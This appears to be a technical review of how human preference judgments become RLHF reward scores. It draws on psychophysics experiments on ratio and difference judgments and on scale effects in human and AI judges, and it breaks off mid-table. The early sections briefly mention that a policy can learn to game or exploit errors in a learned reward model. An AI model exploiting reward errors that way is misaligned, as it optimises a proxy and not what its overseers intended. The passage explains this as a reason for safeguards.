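# Measurement error and functional-form assumptions in reward models learned from human preferences

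## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is trained on the judgments of people or other AI systems to give each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. RLHF is meant for qualities that someone has to judge, such as whether a poem is charming or an explanation is clear, because a program can't check these the way it can run code against tests or compare a sum with the known result.

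Current practice follows that division. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model in eight stages. The mathematics and coding stages used automatic checks for rewards. RLHF came last because the team considered a learned reward especially easy for a model to game and wanted to keep the model's exposure to it as short as possible. That stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

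### From two poems to a trained policy

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives an example of a comparison with no correct answer. In February 2025, Lambert asked two AI models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A uses steady rhymed couplets to describe a fish whose dreams reach past the walls of its bowl. Poem B rhymes more loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory, which makes every lap feel new.

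An annotator reads the prompt and both poems and records which is better. Developers ask for a comparison because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a dataset holds thousands of them.

Next comes the reward model. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number, the reward r. The model scores each poem separately, giving r(A) and r(B). If the annotator chose A, the fitting procedure adjusts the model to make that choice more probable, which widens the reward gap r(A) − r(B). To do this the procedure needs a formula that connects gaps with probabilities:

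P(A chosen over B) = F( (r(A) − r(B)) / s )

The link function F turns a reward gap into the probability that the better answer wins the comparison. The noise scale s describes how random people's choices are; a larger s brings the probability closer to one half. Most reward models use a logistic curve for F, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, and set s to 1.

The last step trains the policy, which is the AI model that will eventually answer users, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces new goldfish poems, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers. No annotator has read these poems. The reward model stands in for the annotators, and where it is wrong the policy can learn to exploit the mistake. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, and maximise

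average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger coefficient β penalizes this movement more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Because the formula subtracts the penalty from the reward, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. Under this objective, the probabilities that the best policy and the starting model assign to any two answers to a prompt determine the reward gap between those answers. Developers can therefore compute the gap in the link function from the probabilities of the starting model and the policy being trained.

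### Who judges, and in what form

An annotator who picks poem A over poem B has made a pairwise choice. A graded choice also records how much better A is. A rating scores one poem on its own, such as 4 out of 5.

Preference data is collected in several formats. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert describes a five-point graded scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models that had no tie, so annotators had to favour one response. Some products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Whatever the format, according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected" and stores the ratings separately, so training doesn't use any grades the annotators gave.

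Ratings and comparisons of the same answers carry slightly different information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two answers on five-point scales, then make a graded choice between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded choice. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators' combined judgment still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases. Two poems can both deserve a 3 even if one is better, so a coarse rating scale hides differences that annotators can see when they compare answers side by side.

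Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes with a model) lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers from data work platforms. Laboratories rarely publish the resulting data. Much of what outsiders know comes from NVIDIA, which releases its HelpSteer datasets along with the method of collection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five people, from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA asked for a relevant degree for scientific questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers invalid.

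Judgments like these now often reach the policy through an AI judge. NVIDIA trained a large language model as a judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), using the HelpSteer3 comparisons, votes from the public comparison website Arena and some synthetic safety data. It used a judge of this kind during policy training for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The judge reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

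In other projects an AI judge replaces the human label altogether. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 human-labelled comparisons from Arena and made a second version of the dataset in which an AI judge supplied every label. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used an AI model to write a structured evaluation of each pair, then discarded the pairs on which the model's verdict contradicted the existing label. This probably removes some wrong labels, but it probably also removes pairs on which reasonable judges differ, and the procedure cannot distinguish the two. Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgments and used an off-the-shelf open reward model to score everything their policy wrote.

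So much of what is called "human feedback" in 2026 is one or two steps removed from human judgment. An AI judge trained on human choices can inherit their errors and add its own.

### What kind of number a judgment supplies

We can tell how much information numbers carry by asking which changes to them would preserve that information. Temperature illustrates the differences well.

Suppose someone ranks three days from coldest to warmest and labels them 1, 2 and 3. The labels 1, 2 and 50 would work equally well, because only the order is meaningful. This is called an ordinal scale, and any transformation that preserves the order is allowed.

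Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The allowed transformations multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as when 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. In both systems, the step from the first temperature to the second equals the step from the second to the third, so it makes sense to compare differences. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10, because 68 is not twice 50.

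Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from a true zero. Its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant, and 300 kelvin is twice 150 kelvin.

A single choice of poem A over poem B shows only which poem the annotator prefers. If an annotator rates three poems 2, 3 and 4, the ratings do not establish that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. Graded choices also order the gaps between poems, since "much better" indicates a larger gap than "slightly better", but they do not measure how much larger.

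The link function gives a fitted reward model's output the form of an interval scale. The predicted choices depend only on (r(A) − r(B)) / s, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Lambert also notes in *Reward Modeling*. Doubling every reward and s together also leaves them unchanged. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a goldfish poem with a score of 5 need not be better in any sense than a tax explanation with a score of 3.

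Human comparisons do not determine where the zero of a reward model's scores lies, which is easy to forget in practice. Chang and colleagues ran their reward model over the chosen answers in three public datasets and got average scores of 17.06, 9.60 and −4.23. They warn readers not to rank the datasets by these figures, since the scores share no zero. Yet the length penalty in their own training run lowered an overlong answer's score only if that score was positive. Adding 10 to every score would fit the human comparisons equally well but change which answers the penalty affects. Relying on the zero in this way may have been a mistake, though the run still improved the model.

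The order of rewards is not enough to determine which style the policy should learn, because the sizes of the differences between them also matter. Suppose a cautious style always yields a goldfish poem with a reward of 2, while a bold style is equally likely to yield a bad poem with a reward of 1 or an excellent one with a reward of 4. The bold style averages 2.5, so training will favour it. If the excellent poem's reward were 2.5 instead, the bold style would average 1.75 and training would favour the cautious one. The order of the three poems is the same in both cases, so an annotator who always picks the better poem would make the same choices.

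Another stage of the Amazon project gives some evidence that gap sizes matter in real training. The team trained the model to search the web, using an AI judge to grade each answer between 0 and 1. A common version of the training algorithm divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread. In a group of 16, a lone success then gets the same weight whether it beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. Chang and colleagues compared this version with an otherwise identical one that left out the division. Without the division, the model did better at every matched evaluation on held-out questions, scoring 55.8 to 64.8 over the run against 49.7 to 58.7. This was one comparison in one project, and the rewards were a judge's grades, not the output of a Bradley-Terry reward model.

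The usual tests of reward models would not catch a distorted scale. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, counts how often a reward model scores the better of two answers above the worse one, so any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the result unchanged.

### Errors in the judgments

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded judgment and what the judge values. Random error, such as when an annotator skims a stanza one day and reads it closely the next, averages out over many repetitions. Systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction, so collecting more of them does not remove it.

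Systematic errors can be hard to identify from the data alone. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers, in which case the annotators made no mistake, or that people may favour what they read last, which would be a systematic error. The later HelpSteer3 data are similarly ambiguous. Annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual questions, tended to choose "slightly better" or near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

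Averaging a hundred thermometer readings gives an estimate of the temperature, but averaging a hundred choices between two poems gives only a proportion, such as 75% for poem A. The difference in reward we infer from that proportion depends on the link function and on how much random error the choices contain.

Most datasets do not have a hundred judgments of the same pair. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four per pair, two from experts and two from crowd workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random to imitate ordinary data collection. A single choice shows which response the annotator preferred, but not how far apart the two responses are. That distance has to come from the assumed formula and from what the reward model learns across many similar pairs.

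The central problem is that training a policy requires rewards whose differences are meaningful, but the data are mostly choices. This raises two questions. The first is how much of a difference in reward comes from the assumed formula and how much comes from the people who judged. The second is how errors in their judgments affect the rewards and the policy trained on them.

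## Asking people for magnitudes and testing whether their answers form a scale

An annotator's choice of poem A over poem B doesn't record how much better A is, and the obvious remedy is to ask. Psychologists have asked people to judge the strength of their sensations since the nineteenth century, and since the 1990s they have had a way to test whether the answers form a scale. Their field, psychophysics, studies how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical strength of its cause. Psychologists can measure a cause such as a light or a tone with an instrument and check people's answers against it, which they can't do with poems.

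### Fechner's law and Stevens's law

Gustav Fechner measured sensation indirectly, through the differences that people can only just notice. Fechner started from Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is a constant fraction c of its intensity I:

ΔI / I = c

Suppose c is 0.1. A person then just notices an increase from 100 units to 110, and also one from 1,000 to 1,100. To this Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. Start at the absolute threshold I₀, the weakest intensity a person can detect, and climb one just noticeable difference at a time. After n steps the intensity is

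I = I₀ × (1 + c)ⁿ

If we measure the sensation by the number of steps, then

n = ln(I / I₀) / ln(1 + c)

So sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity, which is Fechner's law. If c is 0.1, doubling the intensity takes about seven steps, whatever the light's starting intensity.

Experiments can confirm Weber's law, but they can't confirm the assumption Fechner added. They show which differences a person notices, and a barely noticeable step between two dim lights might still feel smaller than a barely noticeable step between two bright ones. (Louis Thurstone later applied a related idea to choices, placing two things close together on a scale if people often disagree about which is better.)

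S. S. Stevens thought that people could report the size of a sensation directly. In Stevens's method of magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a reference light, calls its brightness 10, and asks for numbers for other lights. A light that looks twice as bright should get 20, and one that looks half as bright should get 5. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, summarise what Stevens concluded from such answers. Perceived intensity ψ follows a power law,

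ψ(I) = k × Iᵃ

with a different exponent a for each kind of sensation. Early experiments gave exponents between 0.26 and 0.33 for brightness and about 1.7 for the saturation of red. With an exponent of one third, a light must be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. With an exponent of 1.7, doubling the saturation makes a patch look more than three times as red.

The two laws imply different relative sizes for the same differences. Under Fechner's law, lights of 10, 100 and 1,000 units are evenly spaced in brightness. Under Stevens's law with an exponent of one third, each tenfold increase multiplies the brightness by about 2.15. If the dimmest light has a brightness of 1, the others have 2.15 and 4.64, so the upper gap is more than twice the lower one. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps can change which option is better on average, as it did with the cautious and bold styles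 of goldfish poem.

The same observation can often support either a power law or Fechner's law. *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) discusses an early case, which the Belgian physicist Plateau published in 1872. Plateau gave eight artists a black disk and a white disk and asked each to paint a grey midway between them. The greys came out almost identical, although the artists worked under different lighting. Plateau inferred that a grey looks midway when the ratio of white to grey in physical light equals the ratio of grey to black, as 10 lies midway between 1 and 100. This implies a power law if the artists were matching ratios of sensation, and Fechner's law if they were matching differences. Plateau assumed they were matching ratios, and conceded in a footnote that this had merely seemed "more rational". Narens points out that the experiment doesn't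 show which they were matching.

### What Stevens's method takes for granted

The exponent for brightness or loudness depends more on how the experimenter sets up the task than it should if it were a fact about the senses. Laboratories have reported exponents from 0.24 to 0.85 for loudness alone. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) reviews several causes. A wider range of stimuli tends to give a smaller exponent, and a 1968 review attributed about a third of the variance in Stevens's own table of exponents to range alone. Placing the reference stimulus near the middle of the range tends to give a larger exponent. Stevens also averaged different people's answers, and the power law usually fits these averages better than it fits individuals' answers.

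Stevens never formally stated the assumptions behind the method. Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist, did so in 1996 and distinguished two that are easily confused. The first is that people judge a sensation on a ratio scale. The second is that the number words in the instructions have their ordinary mathematical meaning, so "three times as loud" means a ratio of exactly 3.

The tests of these assumptions mostly use magnitude production, which turns Stevens's task around. The experimenter names a number, and the listener adjusts a tone until it sounds that many times as loud as a starting tone. Write x for the starting tone and x_p for the tone the listener sets when asked for p times the loudness. Narens identified two properties that an experimenter can check with a sound level meter:

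- **Commutativity:** doubling the loudness and then tripling the result leads to the same tone as tripling and then doubling.
- **Multiplicativity:** both of these sequences lead to the tone that the listener sets when asked for six times the loudness in a single step.

Commutativity could easily fail, for example if a listener doubled the intensity when told "twice as loud" but added 30 units when told "three times as loud", whatever the starting tone. Starting from 10 units, the listener would end at 50 if "twice as loud" came first and at 80 if "three times as loud" came first.

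Suppose instead that commutativity holds, along with some milder conditions (for example, that larger numbers lead to louder tones). Narens proved that there is then a scale ψ on which each instruction multiplies loudness by a fixed factor:

ψ(x_p) / ψ(x) = W(p)

This is called the separable form because it separates how loud tones sound to the listener, described by ψ, from what the listener takes each number word to mean, described by W. A twofold step and a threefold step together multiply loudness by W(2) × W(3), whichever comes first. A single sixfold step multiplies it by W(6), which may be different. If W(2) is 2, W(3) is 4 and W(6) is 6, the two steps multiply loudness by 8 and the single step multiplies it by 6. This listener judges loudness consistently, but we can't treat the numbers as the actual ratios of loudness. We can choose a scale on which W(p) equals p, as Stevens assumed,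 only if multiplicativity also holds.

Commutativity does not single out one ratio scale, because if ψ satisfies the equation, so does ψ², with W(p)² in place of W(p). Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) note in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* that researchers can determine which scale a person is using only if multiplicativity holds. The choice of scale matters for averaging because it can change which option has the higher average value. Suppose three tones have values of 1, 2.6 and 4 on ψ. The middle tone has a higher value than a gamble with an even chance of either of the other two, which averages 2.5. On ψ², which fits the listener's settings equally well, the values are 1, 6.76 and 16, and the gamble has the higher value, averaging 8.5.

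The separable form also helps to explain why exponents shift. Stevens's method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the answers and takes its slope as the exponent, but those answers reflect W as well as ψ. If the combined curve bends, the slope depends on which part of the curve the experimenter samples, and averaging over people whose curves bend differently can hide the bends. Bernasconi and Seri derive the effects of range, reference and averaging in this way.

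### What happened when people doubled and tripled

Two psychologists at the University of Regensburg published the first test of Narens's properties in 2000. The ten listeners were the two experimenters and eight students. Each heard a tone of 40 or 55 decibels and adjusted a second tone until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. On other trials, listeners tripled the loudness of a tone they had already doubled, or doubled one they had already tripled. Each listener made every kind of adjustment fifteen times, so the experimenters could test the properties separately for each person.

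The order of doubling and tripling made no significant difference in 17 of 19 tests, but in 16 of those 17 the single sixfold step ended at a different level than the two-step sequences. For most listeners the two-step sequences ended higher, by about 5 decibels on average, which anyone with normal hearing would notice. They ended even higher than the setting for "seven times as loud". One possible explanation was that each adjustment adds a small bias, so two adjustments add it twice. To test this, the experimenters had two of the listeners match the starting tone first and then make the result six times as loud, which also takes two adjustments, but the discrepancy remained.

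Narens concludes that methods which assign a stimulus the number named in the instructions deserve "incredulity", and notes that loudness was one of the areas where their supporters expected them to work best. Other researchers have since tested multiplicativity for brightness, contrast, duration and the size of circles. According to Bernasconi and Seri, it has failed as a general rule in all of these areas.

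Ellermeier and colleagues tested whether people can also use a scale across senses. They showed 20 participants a grey square, played a burst of noise, and asked them, for example, to make the sound three times as loud as the square was bright. Each test went from light to sound and back, or from sound to light and back, so that the experimenters could compare the end points in the same physical units. Each participant made 168 settings.

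The order of doubling and tripling mattered in 7 of 40 tests, when about 4 would be expected by chance at the study's threshold. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40. Asking for "six times" tended to give a higher result than asking for doubling and tripling in succession, whereas in the Regensburg experiment it had given a lower one. So even if we worked out what people mean by "six times" in one task, we could not safely use the answer to correct their numbers in another.

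The evidence for commutativity across the senses is weaker than 33 passes out of 40 suggest. With only 14 settings per sequence, a test can miss a real difference, so a pass is weak evidence of commutativity. A partial replication, *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*, used a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for commutativity as well as against it, and found the evidence inconclusive. Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, attribute the replication to D. Kohler and report violations in 31% of its tests.

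Ellermeier and Kattner then had 13 people make both kinds of adjustment, within one sense and across the two. Each person made 240 settings. The order of doubling and tripling mattered in 2 of 26 tests within a sense, about what chance would produce, and in 9 of 26 tests across the senses. In their Bayesian analysis of the cross-sense tests, the evidence clearly favoured commutativity in 6, clearly counted against it in 3, and was inconclusive in the other 17.

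They also compared the end points of the two routes. If people use a single scale of intensity consistently, doubling and tripling the loudness of a sound should lead to the same level whether or not the route includes a light. For sequences that ended in a sound, the end points differed significantly in 18 of 26 comparisons, and the route that used only sounds ended about 4 to 6 decibels higher on average. For sequences that ended in a light, they differed significantly in 10 of 26 comparisons.

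One explanation is that people's internal reference levels can shift. To make a sound three times as loud as a light is bright, a person needs a reference level for loudness and another for brightness. In a theory developed by the psychologist Jürgen Heller, the order of the steps stops mattering only if the reference level for each sense stays the same whether the person is using its stimulus as the standard or adjusting it. Heller reanalysed the 2021 data with this theory in *A common representation of perceived intensity and the near-miss to cross-modal commutativity*. According to Ellermeier and Kattner, the estimated reference levels shifted between the two roles for all but one participant.

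Ellermeier and Kattner therefore still think that people may have a single scale for loudness and brightness, with reference points that move with the task. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. It could also account for many different mismatches, given a suitable shift in the reference points. A better test would be to move the reference points deliberately, perhaps by changing the background light or noise as they suggest, and predict the effect on the settings.

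### Ratios and differences

People who were asked for ratios might instead have been adding fixed amounts of sensation, which would also satisfy commutativity because adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2.

Warren Torgerson had raised a broader version of this problem in 1961, in a passage that Narens (1997) quotes in *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement*. Some experiments ask people to judge differences between sensations, for example by dividing a range into steps that look equal. Others ask for ratios. If people did both as instructed, plotting one resulting scale against the other should give a straight line. Torgerson found that the graph came close to a straight line only after taking the logarithm of the ratio scale. So when people judged stimuli to be separated by equal differences, they also judged them to be separated by roughly equal ratios.

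In a 1954 experiment by Garner, 18 listeners set a tone between two others, once to make the differences in loudness equal and once to make the ratios equal. Thirteen of them chose the same setting both times. With ordinary numbers, the two tasks have different answers. Between 1 and 9, the number that makes the differences equal is 5, and the number that makes the ratios equal is 3.

Torgerson concluded that people perceive a single relation between two stimuli and describe it as a difference or a ratio depending on which the experimenter requests. Narens later showed that this conclusion, now known as Torgerson's conjecture, follows if people carry out both kinds of instruction on one ratio scale. The units of a ratio scale are arbitrary, so an instruction can have a fixed meaning on it only if its effect is the same in any unit. Multiplying by 3 meets this condition, but adding 5 does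 not, because 5 of one unit may be 50 of another. An instruction to make a sound louder by a given amount must therefore also act as a multiplication on that scale.

If people use only one relation, as conjectured, the order in which they multiply and add should not matter. It does matter in ordinary arithmetic, where tripling 10 and then adding 5 gives 35, while adding 5 and then tripling gives 45. Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann tested the prediction in 2003 with six listeners, who made a tone two or three times as loud and also raised its loudness by the difference they heard between two sample tones. The order made no difference for four of the listeners, which fits the conjecture, but it did for the other two, and the sample was very small.

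Ranking pairs of magnitudes can also show whether someone judges differences and ratios separately. The difference between 6 and 4 is larger than the difference between 2 and 1, but the ratio of 6 to 4 is smaller than the ratio of 2 to 1, so someone who can judge both should rank these pairs differently depending on which one they are asked to judge. Narens notes that some people sometimes do distinguish ratios from differences, so Torgerson's conjecture is probably best taken as a description of most people on most tasks.

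Researchers also disagree about what the single relation is. Michael Birnbaum and others have argued that people subtract even when asked for ratios, while Narens represents the same behaviour as multiplication. A ratio on ψ is a difference on ln ψ, so taking logarithms turns one description into the other, and the fact that Garner's listeners chose the same tone twice can't settle which is right. The choice matters a great deal to anyone averaging the results, because the gaps between values differ on the two scales.

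### Why ratios are hard to report

Unlike the production experiments, magnitude estimation requires people to come up with numbers, and Mertens and colleagues suspected that this causes its own problems. If the reference light is assigned 10, a light that looks a tenth as bright should get 1, and a light that looks ten times as bright should get 100. The ratios are equally large, but 1 is only 9 away from the reference, while 100 is 90 away. Someone who thinks in differences rather than ratios will readily use all the numbers from 0 to 10 for the dimmer lights but hesitate to go as high as 100 for the brighter ones.

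In the first study, 20 people rated eight grey rectangles against a reference set at 10, once with higher numbers for brighter rectangles and once with higher numbers for darker ones. If people were reporting ratios, converting the second set of answers back to the first scale should have reproduced the first set. Instead, answers were more extreme on whichever side of the reference called for numbers below 10. After conversion, the brightest rectangle came out brighter in the second set than in the first, and the darkest came out less dark.

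A second study, with 34 people, removed the need for small numbers. One group used the standard method. The other first said whether a rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference, then used numbers above 10 to say by how much, in either direction. The exponent was 0.44 in the standard group and 0.55 in the other. A power law fitted the standard group's answers better than a straight line, while a straight line fitted the other group's answers better. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces some of the curvature in Stevens's law. To check whether the brighter-or-darker question had caused the difference, they had 19 more people answer it and then use the standard scale. The exponent was 0.42, almost the same as without the question.

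The result does not show that brightness is proportional to light, because the straight line was free to start above or below zero and the fitted exponent was still only a little over a half. In a third study, 36 people judged the saturation of red. The new question format lowered the exponent from 1.99 to 1.73, but the power law still fitted better than a straight line in both groups.

The largest gap in that study was for the palest red, whose average rating was 0.137 with the standard method and 3.808 with the new one, a nearly thirtyfold difference. Part of this gap probably comes from how Mertens and colleagues handled zeros, which made up almost 6% of all the answers in the study. They replaced each zero with 0.001, or one ten-thousandth of the reference, so that they could take logarithms. On a ratio scale, a zero for a visibly pink rectangle would mean that it had no redness at all,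 so whoever entered it was probably treating zero as the bottom of an ordinary rating scale.

### What a test would require for a poem

Researchers have also used Stevens's method beyond the senses. In linguistics, they have used it to estimate how acceptable a sentence sounds, as Keller (2003) discusses in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*. Researchers could naturally ask how charming a goldfish poem is in the same way, but checking the answers as Narens proposed would be much harder.

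An annotator would have to start with one poem, find another twice as charming, and then find a third three times as charming as the second. On a separate occasion, the annotator would start with the same poem but triple first and then double. A listener can do this with a tone by pressing a button, because loudness varies continuously. There is no such control for a poem's charm, so the experimenter would need an enormous stock of poems whose charm varied in steps fine enough that the annotator could always find the right one. The annotator would also have to repeat each search many times without relying on memory of which poem they chose before.

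Then the experimenter would have to compare the end points. In the loudness experiments, the experimenter can use a meter to check whether two settings agree to within a decibel. Here the end points would be two different poems, and the only way to find out whether they are equally charming is to ask the annotator, whose judgments are being tested. The experimenter could ask the annotator to choose between the two poems many times and see whether each wins about half the time. That would test whether the annotator was consistent, but an annotator who reliably favoured longer poems could be consistent too.

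Comparing scores across prompts would require something closer to the experiments with light and sound. An annotator would have to find a poem twice as charming as a tax explanation is clear, then an explanation three times as clear as that poem is charming. Tripling first and then doubling would have to lead to an equally clear explanation. People had trouble doing this consistently even with grey squares and bursts of noise.

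## Whether ratings of written answers form one consistent scale

Almost anyone can give a poem 4 out of 5, though few people could judge it exactly twice as charming as another. Developers collect such scores for helpfulness and other qualities, and some train a reward model to predict them directly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues did this by minimizing the squared error between predicted and recorded scores. Predicting 4 for an answer rated 5 is then penalized as much as predicting 1 for an answer rated 2, as if the steps from 4 to 5 and from 1 to 2 were the same size.

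Scores form one consistent scale only if four conditions hold:

- An answer gets the same score whatever other answers the annotator has seen.
- Equal steps in score stand for equal differences in value.
- When annotators compare two answers, they choose the one with the higher score.
- Different annotators use the categories in the same way.

Unlike Narens's tests of magnitude judgments, these conditions don't require anyone to write a poem to specification, so researchers can study them with ordinary written answers.

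### The same answer in different company

*How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments on ratings of immorality. On ordinary labelled scales, a humiliating prank was rated as immoral as, or more immoral than, an internationally recognized war crime involving murder. Different groups rated the two acts, so this doesn't mean that anyone considered both and judged the prank worse. A person who rates only a prank probably compares it with other pranks, much as we call a dog "big" by comparison with other pets and not with all mammals.

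The strange result disappeared when people used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. Psychologists were already studying whether we judge people more harshly when bad luck makes their actions turn out worse. Replacing the rating scale with magnitude estimation in a recent study of this question led to essentially the opposite conclusion.

Reward models learn from scores that annotators gave while rating very different sets of answers. The same poem may get a 5 after several dull poems and a 3 after several good ones. Scores are even less comparable across prompts, since annotators are likely to judge a tax explanation by the standards of tax explanations.

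Showing people both items doesn't always solve the problem, because the order can matter. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged pairs of wrongs that differed in severity. People who judged the lesser wrong first readily condemned the worse one more strongly, but those who judged the worse one first often condemned both equally. Geiser and colleagues think people avoid calling a wrong "less bad" because it could sound like an excuse. The effect was larger for judgments that reflect on the judge's moral character, so it's more likely to distort ratings of harmful answers than ratings of poems.

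### Whether the steps are equal

Researchers cannot easily test whether equal steps on a rating scale reflect equal differences in value, because nobody has an independent measure of an answer's value. Money offers a partial substitute because the amounts are known exactly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They treat the answers as a record of how models turn outcomes into numbers, not as evidence that models feel anything.

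Marks and Vollberg fitted power laws like Stevens's to the ratings. When a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of the models also rated all the amounts together in a single prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The largest amount is 60 times the smallest, so its rating would be about 2.3 times as high with an exponent of 0.2 and about 55 times as high with an exponent of 0.98.

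Neither curve has to be wrong, because a person may also care less about each extra pound. But the same model produced both, so a ten-point step in its ratings has no fixed meaning. Rating everything at once also changed the format to a numbered list, which could by itself lead a model to spread its answers out. To check this, Marks and Vollberg included a third condition, in which the models rated one amount at a time with their earlier ratings visible. The average exponents, about 0.34 to 0.56, fell between those of the other two conditions, which suggests that comparison accounts for at least part of the difference.

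The ends of the scale may also have added to the curvature. A model that gives +40 to a win of £1 has only ten points left for every larger win. Marks and Vollberg list scales without limits as an extension they haven't yet tested, so we don't know how much of the curvature would remain if the limits were removed. Scores from 1 to 5 have the same problem, since an annotator who gives a good poem a 5 can't give a better one a higher score.

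The closest evidence on helpfulness comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators both rated and compared answers. The helpfulness scores differed by one point in 58.0% of cases when annotators slightly preferred one answer, and by three or four points in 93.4% when they strongly preferred one. Larger differences in score therefore go with stronger preferences, but the step from 1 to 2 could still be larger than the step from 4 to 5. A more direct test would compare how often annotators choose the higher-scored answer in pairs scored 1 and 2 and in pairs scored 4 and 5. If choices are equally noisy at both ends of the scale, equal steps should give equal proportions. NVIDIA has released the ratings and comparisons needed for this test.

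### How the numbers on the scale change the scores

The numbers printed on a scale can change how people interpret it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a 1991 experiment in which a scale had the same verbal labels at its two ends but was numbered either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. People chose the lower half less often when it contained negative numbers. They seem to have read 0 as the absence of a quality and −5 as the presence of its opposite.

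Jo and colleagues then looked for similar effects in AI judges. Five models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range. Jo and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. Changing one feature shifted scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20% of texts into a different third of the scale.

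Rounding explains some of this. A text that gets 0.7 on a 21-point scale can only get 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale, even if the judge's opinion of it is the same. Rounding can't explain the effect of negative numbers, because a scale from −2 to +2 has as many points as one from 1 to 5. Toxicity scores were especially sensitive to negative numbers, perhaps because toxicity runs from none to a lot and has no obvious opposite. A detailed rubric didn't make the scores more stable, but letting the open models reason for longer did. The main tests ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so their results may overstate the problem for judges that reason at length.

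Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, which largely avoided the rounding problem. If the range made no difference, the three sets of scores would match after rescaling. The scores matched well for tasks such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less well for open-ended answers and summaries, which are closer to what reward models score.

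Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The difficulty of using finer scales doesn't by itself explain this order, since agreement would then have been worst on the 0–100 scale. Models and people may have learned different habits for familiar ranges, such as marks out of ten, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

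### When ratings and choices disagree

People sometimes prefer one of two options when they judge each separately, but the other when they see them side by side. Marks and Vollberg mention these preference reversals and the common explanation that some qualities are hard to judge alone but easy to compare. A reader may not notice that a poem's rhythm is uneven until they see it next to a smoother poem.

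In the best-known test for AI training, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo score answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. They separately collected choices between the same answers, with ties allowed, and checked whether the scores and choices agreed.

| Outcome | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) |
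|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal scores, but one answer chosen | 27.5% | 29.7% |
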